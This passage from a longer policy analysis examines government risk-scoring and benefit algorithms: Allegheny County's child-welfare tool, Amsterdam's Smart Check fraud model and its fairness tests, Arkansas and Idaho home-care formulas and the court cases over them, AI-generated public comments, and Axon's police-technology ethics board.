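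### What an override could not settle

A screener can disregard an old jail record in one case but cannot remove jail records from the model. The first version drew on 21 data sources, including jail bookings and publicly funded mental health and drug treatment. Families who pay for treatment privately have no such treatment records. The extra data does not always count against poorer families, and the department says that receiving public benefits lowered the score for 45% of families. The second version kept the jail records but dropped public benefits and most mental health and drug treatment records. The county dropped them because the incoming data had changed and no longer matched the data used to build the model, not because it had judged the use of benefit records unfair. It could therefore bring the same data back if the technical problem were resolved.

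The county also could not use overrides to settle what it should predict. The department found that supervisors often rejected the high-risk default when the child was older and the allegation did not seem like abuse or neglect. Such children may still face serious danger. In hospital data, children with the top score were about 21 times as likely as those with the lowest to need treatment for self-inflicted injury or suicide. Screeners were judging whether a report required an investigation, while the tool estimated what might happen over two years. Some overrides were therefore disagreements about the standard, and it would be wrong to count them all as corrections or as mistakes.

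The department wanted screeners to agree with the tool more often. In 2019 it wrote that its defaults had produced only "minimal additional concurrence" and that it was considering a stronger approach for very high and very low scores. At that time the low-risk default applied to scores below 11 if all the children were at least 12. It now covers scores up to 12 and children as young as 7. This may spare families needless investigations, but more reports about young children now need a supervisor's override before they can be investigated. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, used transcripts of discussions among caseworkers outside Allegheny County and found that they ignored middling scores, paid attention to extreme ones, and rarely changed their decisions to match the scores.

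Screeners and supervisors do not decide whether the county should score families at all. In discussion groups with 35 people, including parents, lawyers and social workers, many objected to scoring itself. They saw it as wider surveillance, wanted families to have more say in decisions about such tools, and thought the money would do more good if given directly to families. The department replied in its 2024 review that their concerns "did not appear justified", noting that the researchers had not shown participants the evidence on racial gaps. That evidence at least partly addresses the worry about bias, but not whether people want their treatment records used to judge them as parents. Only the screener and the supervisor can see the score, which protects families from stigma but makes it hard for a parent to contest it.

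According to the county's web page in October 2026, the tool was still in use and the department had helped other places consider similar ones. Oregon's human services department ended its Safety at Screening Tool within weeks of an Associated Press investigation into racial disparities in this kind of scoring. Project Milk Carton also describes an Illinois tool that gave more than 4,100 children at least a 90% chance of death or serious injury, but failed to flag children who later died. The Illinois agency's director shut it down in December 2017. Both agencies still had to decide which calls to investigate, and about two-thirds of states do this with a version of a checklist that staff fill in by hand.

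## Amsterdam's welfare algorithm and the recipients who opposed it

Welfare recipients in Amsterdam objected through an official advisory council, whereas the parents and social workers who opposed scoring families did so in researchers' discussion groups. The recipients told the city to abandon its algorithm, Smart Check, about a year before it scored live applications. The city tested Smart Check at length anyway, then stopped in November 2023 because it could not be sure that the algorithm treated people equally.

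### After the childcare benefits scandal

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019, the year the Dutch childcare benefits scandal became public. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025), an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, reports that the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Many families fell into debt, and the Dutch government resigned in 2021.

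*Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG* (Çapkurt, 2025), a Dutch law journal article, describes how staff at the national benefits office checked claims that a model had picked out as risky. The staff knew that a claim had a high score but not why. They later told the accountancy firm PwC that they might have searched parents' documents extra carefully for evidence that confirmed the score. PwC could not reconstruct how the scores had affected individual parents, partly because the office's records were poor.

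Amsterdam also had a history of treating welfare applicants with suspicion. Until 2007 it visited every applicant at home, and it also used a scorecard that counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors. By 2019 a caseworker read each application and passed the doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong, but they could still delay the applicant's payments.

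The city wanted an algorithm, instead of caseworkers, to choose whom to investigate, so that the city would investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of its investigations. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and hoped to keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection by catching mistakes before it overpaid them.

### Fifteen inputs and three employees

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each input, so an official can see what raised or lowered a score. It used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality, age and postcodes, which can indirectly reveal ethnic background. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model flagged any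 application that scored above 0.56.

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. If caseworkers had wrongly suspected one group more often than another, the model could learn to do the same. The city admitted that labeling old cases as "worth investigating" was partly subjective. Over half of the training cases carried that label, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, so problems were far more common in the training data than among ordinary applicants.

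In *Researchworthiness*, a public Algorithm Register entry about Smart Check, the city says three employees handled each flagged application. One checked whether it really needed investigating, another investigated it and gave advice, and a third, from a different department, made the decision. The first employee used a checklist of six questions, such as whether the model's three most important data points clearly suggested a problem and whether the applicant lived in supported housing. The city also trained staff to avoid automation bias.

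Çapkurt thinks Article 22 of the GDPR probably did not apply to Smart Check, because the first employee had real discretion, unlike the bank staff in the SCHUFA case. This is plausible, but a checklist, like Uber's protocols, only shows what the employee was supposed to do. The number of flags the employee rejected would be better evidence of discretion.

Before the pilot, the city assessed the likely effects on privacy and human rights and the risks of using AI. Its data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project. The commission advises the city executive under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Reglement van de Commissie Persoonsgegevens Amsterdam* (2021), so it works like an ethics board without a veto. Çapkurt, who defends the city's position on Article 22, is the commission's vice-chair. Deloitte had a €35,000 contract with the city and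 had earlier developed the national benefits office's risk model.

The city also told applicants about the algorithm on the application form and let them opt out, but nobody did. Some may not have noticed the option, and others may have feared that opting out would look suspicious.

### The recipients' objection

City staff presented Smart Check to the Participation Council in the autumn of 2021. The council had up to 15 members, who were welfare recipients, advocates and representatives of interest groups. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member who had helped found a group for women on welfare in the 1970s, says the members wanted to know whether the system worked for or against them. They were still not persuaded after two more meetings.

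In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop, according to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research website. The model then still used applicants' year of birth, and the members considered it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of fraud. They thought it disproportionate to process so much personal data to find so few irregularities. They also objected to the city using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control.

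The members estimated that about 3% of applications were fraudulent. An example with invented accuracy figures shows why this matters. Suppose that 1,600 people apply at that rate of fraud, and that a tool catches 80% of the fraudulent applications and wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

| Illustration | Fraudulent | Not fraudulent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 38 | 155 | 193 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 1,397 | 1,407 |
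| All applications | 48 | 1,552 | 1,600 |

Of the 193 people flagged, 155 are innocent, or about four in five. The tool wrongly flags only 10% of innocent applicants, but there are so many of them that the wrong flags outnumber the correct ones. To get the innocent share down to half, the tool would have to cut that rate to about 2.5%.

This calculation overstates the problem with Smart Check in one way, because the model looked for all serious errors in applications, including honest mistakes. If 10% of applications had such an error, the same tool would flag 128 people correctly and 144 wrongly, so 53% of its flags would be wrong. That is close to what Amsterdam's investigators were already finding without an algorithm. The calculation also doesn't show that the algorithm was worse than the caseworkers, who wrongly suspected people as well. The council argued that neither method justified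 running every applicant's data through a risk model. Better accuracy would have weakened that argument but not refuted it.

The city acted on the first objection by removing age and other variables that might discriminate, and by reducing the number of inputs. It also took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly. But it did not stop the project, and the council withdrew after six months of involvement. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubts that the whole council would ever have supported Smart Check, because its members were so emotional about the benefits system and so afraid of another scandal.

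The council could only advise, whereas a government that skips a legally required public comment period can lose its rule, as happened with Arkansas's home-care algorithm. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* warns officials that the city will sometimes decide against what residents say, and advises them to be clear from the start about how much influence residents will have. The recipients could help choose the inputs but could not stop the model.

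### Which mistakes the city chose to share out equally

The city had to decide what would make a model fair. Researchers have proposed dozens of mathematical definitions of fairness, and Lighthouse Reports applied four of them to the city's first model, comparing applicants with and without Dutch nationality.

| Measure | Question | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | What share of the group does the model flag? | 34.58% | 53.04% |
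| False discovery rate | What share of the people it flags have done nothing wrong? | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | What share of the whole group does it flag wrongly? | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | What share of the people who did nothing wrong does it flag? | 25.86% | 43.88% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on three of these measures, but it treated Dutch applicants worse on the false discovery rate, meaning that a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake.

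City officials chose the false positive share because investigations can be distressing even when they find nothing, and they wanted each group to bear an equal part of that burden. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it measured the model's efficiency rather than its effect on vulnerable groups.

The city's definition of fairness could still leave applicants who did nothing wrong more likely to be flagged in one group than in another. A group's false positive share is its false positive rate multiplied by the proportion of its members who did nothing wrong. From the table, that proportion is about 53% for Dutch applicants and 40% for the others. If the city had brought the non-Dutch share down to 13.70%, it would have met its definition, but a non-Dutch applicant who did nothing wrong would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch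 one. The two measures can't both be equal across groups that have problems at different rates, unless the model never flags anyone wrongly. The city's own investigators also judged which applicants had problems, and they may have been stricter with some groups.

### A biased model and biased caseworkers

In May 2022 the city ran the model on recent applications. Investigators then rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. By the city's measure, the model was about 30% more likely to flag people wrongly if they did not have Dutch nationality, and almost twice as likely if their nationality was non-Western. It was also 14% more likely to flag men wrongly.

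The team then applied the same test to its caseworkers, which few governments do before they introduce an algorithm. The caseworkers were also biased, but in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the team changed how much each past case counted in its training. They gave more weight to Western nationals whose cases had deserved investigation and to non-Western nationals whose cases had not, and less weight to the rest. The model was not given anyone's nationality, but it could use other facts that differ between groups. If migrants tend to have more registered addresses, for example, a model that treats several addresses as a warning sign will flag more migrants. The new weights made such patterns less predictive in the training data.

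The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, and in the city's internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. However, the team had corrected only for nationality. The bias against men remained, the gap in false discovery rates grew, and full-time parents who had done nothing wrong became even more likely than non-parents to be flagged.

Hans de Zwart, a former director of the digital rights group Bits of Freedom who advised the city informally, warned officials in a letter that a model that treats migrants fairly overall can still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain areas. Bias is harder to detect in smaller groups because there are fewer cases to test. De Zwart also questioned whether the city could legitimately use past behaviour to predict what particular residents would do.

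### The live pilot

The city's elected council learned of Smart Check in March 2023, just before the pilot began and after staff had been working on it for years. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green Party member, thought an algorithm for fraud prevention deserved a debate, but felt officials were informing the council rather than asking it.

Between April and August 2023 the model scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408, or 26%. Caseworkers normally flagged far fewer, about 7%, although the two percentages may be based on different groups of people. The flags now had consequences, because the first employee could send an applicant on to an investigator.

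The direction of the bias also changed, as the results from each stage show.

| Who selected people | Whom they were more likely to flag wrongly |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women and Dutch nationals |
| First model | Men and non-Dutch nationals, especially non-Western ones |
| Reweighted model in tests | Men, but with little difference by nationality |
| Reweighted model in the pilot | Women and Dutch nationals |

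Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged in the pilot. Lighthouse Reports found that applicants with children were also more likely to be wrongly flagged, which the city had not checked for.

The model probably flagged too many applicants because it was trained on cases in which more than half the people deserved investigation, which made its threshold of 0.56 too low for ordinary ones. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold, but it found no equally clear explanation for the reversed bias.

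The pilot was too small to show whether the model treated men and women differently. For example, if 200 of the 408 flags were wrong and half of the applicants were women, a 22% gap would mean about 110 wrongly flagged women and 90 men. Even if the model treated men and women alike, chance would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five.

The accounts also differ on how well the model found errors. Openresearch.amsterdam reports that it seemed to do better than the old method, with fewer wrong flags, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations increased, while the selection of applications that deserved one hardly improved. Because privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, city staff ran tests that Lighthouse Reports had designed and gave it only the totals. The city also could not fully reproduce its earlier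 results. Because the model replaced the caseworkers' selection during the pilot, nobody could compare the two on the same applications. Neither claim about effectiveness is therefore well established, but both sides agree that the city had not shown the model to be free of discrimination.

### The decision to stop

In early November 2023 de Zwart formally advised the city to end the project. He argued that the algorithm might automate unequal treatment and that the city had not shown it was useful enough to justify that risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the member of the city executive responsible for social affairs, announced the end of the pilot. The team had wanted about 12 more months to improve the model.

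Groot Wassink later told the elected council that it would have been hard to defend an algorithm with an enormous bias, and that some parties would rightly have criticised him for it. The council was what Bovens calls a forum, a body to which Groot Wassink had to answer. The people who ran the bias tests wanted to continue, but Groot Wassink acted on the results because he expected to have to defend them in public.

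Çapkurt criticises his reasoning because nobody can rule out bias with certainty. If the city required that certainty, it could not use any model or any caseworker. Çapkurt thinks the city should have asked how much bias was acceptable and how to reduce the worst of it.

The elected council held a technical session on Smart Check in March 2024 and agreed on 17 April not to continue it. The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus the €35,000 for Deloitte, but warned that the estimate was rough because various existing teams had done the work.

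### Whether the safeguards worked

There is a good case that Amsterdam's safeguards worked. The city found the first model's bias before the model could affect anyone, kept the live test short and stopped when the results were poor. A city that hid its results might have kept the system running for years. Rotterdam, unlike Amsterdam, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare fraud model flagged vulnerable groups too often. Amsterdam also gave journalists its model and documents soon after they asked, which is why outsiders know so much about the failure.

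IJmker and de Zwart take a less favourable view. In March 2022 the recipients had explained why the city should stop, but it continued for another 20 months. IJmker thinks that the city's many protocols obscured political questions, such as when it may profile people at all and what counts as bias. The money could also have paid for staff to contact residents in person.

These views conflict less than they seem to. The tests were a good way for the city to judge whether Smart Check was fairer and more accurate than its caseworkers. The recipients had asked whether the city should score welfare applicants, which no test could settle. If the pilot had gone well, the city would probably have extended it over their objection. Amsterdam collected better evidence than most, including evidence about its own staff, but it did not seek the prior public approval that Green recommends. Its elected council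 decided only after the pilot had failed.

In an earlier vote, council members could have set conditions, such as the largest gap between groups that they would accept, before staff had a project to defend. Groot Wassink would then not have had to judge, after the pilot, what level of bias was too high. But an earlier vote would not necessarily have been wiser, because in 2021 the members would not have known that the model was biased against migrants or that the caseworkers were biased against women.

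Ending Smart Check left the caseworkers in charge. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, calls this "a bit like no decision", because the old process has biases too. The consultant Jiahao Chen asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. One reason is that a model applies the same bias to every applicant, while caseworkers differ and can change their minds when they learn something new. The city's own figures still showed a bias across the caseworkers' decisions as a whole, so an individual applicant may not have been much better off with them.

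When asked about discrimination in the existing process, van der Vliet replied that the Participation Council had always said it was there. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times. The Participation Council could not press for the report because it no longer existed. Gemeente Amsterdam (2024) records that the elected council abolished it on 24 January 2024, two months after the pilot ended, because an evaluation had found that the participation system was not working properly. Until the city designed a replacement, it would consult organisations that represent welfare recipients, but no ordinance would govern how it did so.

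## Arkansas's home-care algorithm and the missing public comment

Amsterdam's welfare recipients could only advise the city, but seven disabled people in Arkansas persuaded a judge to stop a home-care algorithm statewide. The judge did so because officials had not properly told the public they were adopting the algorithm, and did not have to decide whether it worked.

### From nurses' judgement to fixed tiers

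Medicaid is the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes. States run it with federal money and under federal rules. A state can get federal permission, known as a waiver, to spend some of that money on help at home for people who qualify for a nursing home. An aide, or sometimes a paid relative, gets them out of bed, washes them and makes their meals. In Arkansas, a nurse used to decide how many hours of help each person needed, up to 56 a week for younger adults.

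In January 2016 the state merged two such programmes into one, ARChoices, and took the decision about hours of care away from the nurses. The Arkansas Department of Human Services had used a computer questionnaire since 2013 to decide who qualified for help. It now also used the answers to set the hours, through a method called Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs).

InterRAI, a non-profit network of health researchers, designed the method. Only about 60 items on its long questionnaire affected the hours. The software scored these items and followed a flowchart to put each person in a tier, and everyone in a tier got the same allowance. For some people, scoring a three instead of a four on a single item meant losing dozens of hours a month. The method determined how the tiers compared with one another, and the state decided how many hours each tier got.

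Nurses still asked the questions, but they could no longer change the result. Kevin De Liban, then a lawyer at the non-profit Legal Aid of Arkansas, recalls them telling clients that the computer had decided.

Bradley Ledgerwood, a town alderman with cerebral palsy whose parents look after him, went from 56 hours of home care a week to 32. Ethel Jacobs, who was about 90 and had Alzheimer's disease, went from 46 to 35, according to Davis, in *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit*. The plaintiffs in the later state case said their hours were cut by 43% on average, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*. The consequences included people going without food, staying in soiled clothing and facing a higher risk of falls, according to Midpage (2017), a digest of the same ruling.

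The state argued that nurses' discretion had invited favouritism and that many people gained hours under the new method. Recipients replied that the state had produced no evidence of favouritism and no figures on how many people gained or lost hours. At one point 196 people had appealed and only nine had won, most of them Legal Aid clients who argued about procedure.

### What the courts decided

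Legal Aid first sued in federal court, in May 2016, on behalf of Jacobs and Ledgerwood. Ledgerwood left the case after winning his own appeal. After a three-day trial that October, the judge ruled in *Jacobs v. Gillespie* (Marshall, 2016) that the department had not adequately explained in writing why it was cutting Jacobs's hours, but rejected her claim that the state had no ascertainable standards for setting hours. Jacobs died eleven days after the ruling. Because the department only had to explain its cuts better in writing, it changed its notices and started using the algorithm again.

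In January 2017 Ledgerwood and six others sued in state court over how the department had adopted the rule. The department's public notice in late 2015 had covered the renewal and merger of the programmes. The plaintiffs said it contained nothing specific about RUGs, so a reader would not have known that nurses would lose their discretion. The department answered that it had substantially complied with the notice requirements and that recipients knew about the change anyway. Judge Wendell Griffen temporarily barred the department from cutting the seven plaintiffs' hours, and the state supreme court unanimously upheld that order in November 2017.

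On 14 May 2018 Griffen ruled that the notice had not described the specific nature and significance of the change. He barred the department from using RUGs for anyone in Arkansas until it adopted the rule properly. His order covered a programme of 8,800 people, whereas the federal case had corrected one woman's letter.

The department returned three days later with an emergency rule containing the same method. Arkansas law lets an agency skip public notice for up to 120 days if legislators approve and the agency explains in writing that the public faces imminent peril. Griffen called this "a manufactured emergency" and held the department in contempt. The state supreme court reversed the contempt finding in 2019 because the order had required only that the rule be lawfully adopted, and the emergency process is a lawful way to adopt one. Chief Justice Kemp dissented in *Ark. Dep't of Human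 Servs. v. Ledgerwood* (2019), pointing out that the official who signed the emergency justification had testified that she knew of no facts showing a peril.

The Arkansas Supreme Court never fully reviewed Griffen's May 2018 ruling. It dismissed the appeal as moot after the department adopted a new rule and a court found that it had done so properly and lifted the ban, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019).

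Arkansas might not have been able to go back to relying on nurses' discretion. De Liban thought it could, but the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018) reports that the department believed the federal waiver required the algorithm, and that a federal Medicaid official agreed, writing that the government would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion". A comment period on the state rule could not have changed that federal condition.

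### The errors that came out in court

Lawyers found serious mistakes in the algorithm, but neither judgment against the state depended on them. During the federal trial, De Liban asked Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor who had developed the method, to work out Jacobs's category from her answers. After a break, a lawyer for the state admitted that the software had used the wrong calculation, and the state restored Jacobs's hours.

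The software vendor had installed a version of the algorithm that did not account for diabetes. Fries later estimated that this had disadvantaged about 19% of recipients, though he considered the choice between versions marginal and would not call it an error. New York used the same version. The vendor had also coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, and its president admitted the mistake. The Markup (2020) reports that the two faults together reduced the care hours of hundreds of people. Some officials suggested in emails that people who had not appealed had given up their right to object, although those people could not have known about a fault that the department itself had missed. Another official felt that compensating them was the right thing to do.

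AI Now Institute's *Litigating Algorithms* (2018) notes that the faults were found only during litigation, after a careful examination of the code and its technical documents. Unlike Allegheny's screeners, who could compare a wrong score with the family's records, an Arkansas nurse could not see that the software had ignored a client's diabetes, even with the client in front of her.

### How notice and comment works

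Suppose that in 2015 the department had published the version of the algorithm its vendor later installed, and a diabetic man's daughter had noticed that diabetes had no effect on the result.

Arkansas generally requires 30 days' notice of a proposed rule, and she could have commented during that time. If a rule affects Medicaid costs, Arkansas Code's *§ 25-15-503. Additional rule procedure* (2018) also requires the department to send it to two legislative committees at least 30 days before comments close. Legislators would then have had the proposal while she could still write to them about it.

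After the comment period, the agency decides whether to change the rule. Courts applying the federal Administrative Procedure Act, the model for many state laws, expect an agency to explain its final rule and answer significant comments. An agency under that duty would have had to respond to the daughter, but it could have done so by telling her that the difference was marginal, much as Fries later argued, or by switching versions.

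If it had, someone harmed by the rule could have gone to court. The judge would have checked whether the agency followed the procedure and gave reasons that fitted the evidence, but would not have chosen a better algorithm. An agency that loses can usually adopt the same rule again with proper notice or better reasons. Green's proposal would go further by requiring agencies to get the public's approval as well as its comments.

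An agency that wants useful comments on a model has to publish more than a sentence about "an objective tool". The table shows what Arkansas could have published and what readers might have found.

| Published material | What a reader could have found |
|---|---|
| Inputs: the items that count, with definitions | Only about 60 items mattered, and diabetes was not among them |
| Logic: the flowchart or weights, and the hours for each tier | A one-point difference could cost dozens of hours |
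| Test results: old and new hours for a sample of current recipients, by medical condition | How large the cuts were, and who would bear them |
| Reviewer's powers: who can change the result, and on what grounds | Nurses could no longer adjust the hours |

None of these would have exposed the cerebral palsy fault, because the mistake was in the vendor's code, not the method. The fault in Jacobs's case came out because Fries worked through her answers and got a different result from the software. An agency could let the public make the same comparison by publishing a calculator that runs the real software, along with worked examples that show the correct hours.

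A flowchart that fits on 20 pages is easy to publish. A recipient's family would learn nothing from the weights of a large neural network, so the test results and the calculator would matter more. Vendors may object that the details are trade secrets. An agency has the most leverage before it buys the software, so it could make publication a condition of the contract.

Fries sees little need for ordinary people to understand the method, comparing it to his washing machine, which isn't simple either. But the owner of a washing machine can see whether the clothes come out clean, while a care recipient sees only her own hours. She can't tell whether other people with the same needs got more, so the test results would be very valuable.

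### When a changed model needs a new round

RUGs did not retrain itself, but many newer models change regularly. Canada's visa triage model, for example, is retrained every three months. If each of those updates needed 30 days of comment, a proposal would be open for a third of the year, and few people would keep reading. But an agency that could skip comment on all updates could consult on a mild model and then replace it with a harsh one.

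Griffen's reasoning suggests how to decide which software updates count as new rules. He treated RUGs as a rule because it clearly departed from past practice, applied generally and affected people in the future. An update that adds jail records, predicts a different outcome, moves the cut-off or removes a reviewer's power to override meets all three conditions, even if the software keeps its name, while one that fixes a typing error meets none.

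Ordinary retraining is harder to classify because officials may not intend any change in policy. The original rule could set a limit in advance. For instance, the agency could run the old and new models on the same files and open a new comment period if more than 5% of people would lose hours, or 440 people in a programme of 8,800. The US Food and Drug Administration similarly lets makers of AI medical devices get a plan for future changes approved in advance and then update the device within that plan. An agency would also have to add up small changes, because four updates in a year that each reduce hours for 4% of people could affect 16% of them without crossing the limit.

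### Idaho and the right to contest a decision

Idaho built its own formula to set budgets for people with severe disabilities. Around 2011, some budgets fell by as much as 42%. When people asked how the state had calculated them, it refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. The ACLU of Idaho sued in 2012, in *K.W. v. Armstrong*.

The case rested on due process, the constitutional guarantee that the government will not take away something a person is entitled to without a fair procedure. A fair procedure includes explaining the decision and giving the person a real chance to dispute it. Each individual has this right, so a state could hold a proper comment period and still violate it by sending letters that recipients cannot understand.

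The federal court found that the state gave participants no explanation when it refused them money, and that they had no written standards to consult. The hearing officers who decided their appeals would say they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question the formula's result. According to an entry in the AI Incident Database, the court declared the algorithm unconstitutional in 2016.

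Accuracy mattered more in Idaho than in Arkansas. The evidence showed that Idaho had thrown out most of its data as unreliable and built its formula on the rest. The court treated cuts based on such a formula as arbitrary, which is a due process problem in itself. Griffen had no reason to examine the accuracy of RUGs, because even a perfectly accurate method would have needed the same public notice.

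The remedies also differed. Arkansas could comply by publishing a proper notice, but Idaho had to replace its formula, and by 2018 the plaintiffs were working with the state on a new one. But due process usually helps people only after the state has cut their support, and then only if somebody sues. Public comment happens before the cuts and costs people very little.

A Nebraska case now combines the two grounds. In 2025 the state began using a newer interRAI assessment to set budgets for people with developmental disabilities. Legal Aid of Nebraska's *First Amended Petition for Review of an Administrative Agency Decision* (2026) concerns Nicholas Bessey, whose annual budget fell from about $194,000 to about $126,000. The letter announcing the new budget gave no dollar amount and said his level "has not changed".

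His sister appealed and listed answers in the assessment that she said were wrong, including those about his medications and his need for help with meals. The director of the state's disability division rejected the appeal because the sister had not shown that correcting any answer would change his funding. She had little way to show this because, according to the petition, the regulations do not contain the scoring method. The petition argues that the state denied Bessey due process and also broke state law by never adopting the criteria as a rule, which in Nebraska requires a public hearing.

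Flatwater Free Press' *Benefits slashed* reports that of roughly 3,400 people, more than half kept the same funding, about a quarter got more and nearly 600 got less. By the end of January 2026, more than 230 families had appealed, and the department had not reversed any decisions. The department defends the tool as a broader assessment than the old one and says that 717 more people have gained access to services. By September, almost 900 people had cuts, according to KFF Health News' *Nebraska Pioneers AI Program To Remove Medicaid Funding For Residents With Disabilities* (2026). Nebraska DHHS's *DHHS to Pursue RFP Process for interRAI Evaluation* (2026) had announced a week earlier that the state would hire an independent firm to evaluate its use of the tool. The state was responding to families' complaints, but more than a year too late for the families to shape the design.

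Those families know things that the designers may not. Doug Straub, who is 45, cannot walk or speak. His assessor correctly marked wandering and verbal abuse as "not present", but his father argues that this makes a man who can do nothing for himself look easier to care for. In Arkansas, an assessor recorded that an amputee had no foot problems. A parent reading a draft questionnaire could have raised either point in a short letter.

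### Who comments, and whether agencies listen

Parents rarely read draft rules. According to the Arkansas department's notices page, one proposed change to dental rates and limits drew no comments. People who need help to get out of bed are unlikely to look for such notices, and most would depend on a group like Legal Aid to find them.

Organised interests are better at using public comment to influence rules. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied 40 rules from four US federal agencies. Businesses sent more than half of the comments, and agencies tended to change their final rules in the direction businesses wanted, while other commenters had little visible effect. Sending many comments does not by itself make up for this advantage. In *Lost in the Flood?*, Steven Balla and colleagues examined more than 1,000 mass letter-writing campaigns aimed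 at the US Environmental Protection Agency and found that the agency was less likely to change a rule in response to them than in response to other kinds of comment.

This is discouraging for the public, but less so for somebody who has found a missing diagnosis. An agency can dismiss 10,000 identical letters opposing cuts as a disagreement about policy, but it has to answer technical objections, such as a single letter showing that the flowchart omits diabetes.

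The federal procedure act exempts rules about public benefits from its public comment requirement. The US health department voluntarily took comments on them for more than 50 years, then withdrew that policy in 2025. Medicaid waivers and Medicare have separate comment requirements, and states have their own laws, so the effect varies by programme.

Public comment gave home-care recipients in Arkansas only limited protection. The missing comment period had given Legal Aid a way to stop the first system. The department then went through the ordinary procedure, and the state moved to a different algorithmic system, over which recipients had no veto. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by TechTonic Justice, the advocacy group that De Liban now leads, reports that the new system found 30% of the people in the programme entirely ineligible. Many lost their care before they could appeal. They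 sued, and the state settled for almost $500,000 and agreed to fix its appeals and notices.

### Comments that nobody wrote

Fake comments were a problem before good language models existed. The New York attorney general found in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments on a 2017 federal rule about internet providers were fake. Broadband companies had paid for a campaign that used real people's names without their consent, and one college student had sent 7.7 million comments under made-up names.

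In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used a language model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed Idaho Medicaid waiver and submitted them to the federal website. They made up more than half of the 1,810 comments received. People he asked to tell the generated comments from the human ones did no better than chance. He then told the officials, who removed them. His model was very weak by today's standards, so nobody should expect to spot such comments by reading them now.

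Fake comments most easily fool an agency that counts comments like votes, but false factual claims are more dangerous to one that reads for substance. If someone submits comments from 500 invented nurses describing patients who gained hours of care under a new method, officials may believe them, and checking whether each nurse exists takes time. Requiring proof of identity would help, but it would also deter recipients who fear annoying the office that pays for their care.

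Language models also make it easier for real people to take part. A man who can't hold a pen could dictate what happened when his care hours fell and get a clear letter that cites the right page of the proposal. A ban on AI-written comments would exclude him as well as fake commenters, so it makes more sense for agencies to check whether a comment expresses a real person's views than whether AI wrote it.

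Agencies have also started using AI to read comments. In 2025 the UK government tried a tool called Consult on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. The tool proposed themes, officials checked and refined them, and the tool then sorted the responses. The government reported that the results closely matched those of officials working by hand.

Agreement on the main themes is a reasonable test of a tool that sorts responses to an opinion survey, but not of one that sorts comments on a proposed algorithm. If 5,000 people write that the cuts are cruel and one writes that the flowchart omits diabetes, the tool can sort nearly every comment correctly and still put that one under "concerns about health". An agency could check for this with the method that works for reviewers of individual files, by planting twenty comments that each describe a real technical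 flaw and counting how many reach the official who can change the rule.

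## Axon's ethics boards and face recognition on police cameras

Unlike a public agency changing its home care rules, a company adding a feature to a police camera usually doesn't have to publish its proposal first, so the American company Axon set up its outside ethics board in 2018 by choice and on its own terms. Axon, called Taser until 2017, makes stun weapons and body cameras and sells software that drafts police reports. According to the Associated Press' *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*, it is the dominant US supplier of body cameras, so a feature it adds can reach many police forces.

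### What the first board could see and do

The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) describes an eleven-member board with backgrounds in AI, privacy, policing and civil liberties. Its job was to advise the company, "not to formally approve particular products". Axon chose the first members, who then suggested others. Each member could receive $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of two full meetings, though some turned the meeting fee down or gave it to charity.

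The board had no veto, but it had unusually good access. Members sent detailed questions to Axon's engineers and reported that the company answered all of them. In return, they signed non-disclosure agreements. They could speak freely about products Axon had made public but not about products it dropped, so the public could never learn about some of the board's successes.

Most of the civil liberties and racial justice advocates Axon invited refused to join, partly because of these agreements. In a 2018 letter, the digital rights group EFF and other organisations asked the board to accept from the outset that some products are unethical to deploy in any form. The board instead adopted a framework for weighing the benefits and harms of each use, so it could later accept a product it had rejected.

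### The advice Axon took

The board spent most of its first year on face recognition. It considered three uses of the technology on body cameras: identifying drivers who have forgotten their licences, finding missing people whose families had registered them, and spotting people on a local "most wanted" list. The members had picked these as some of the less controversial uses but found all three more complicated than they looked.

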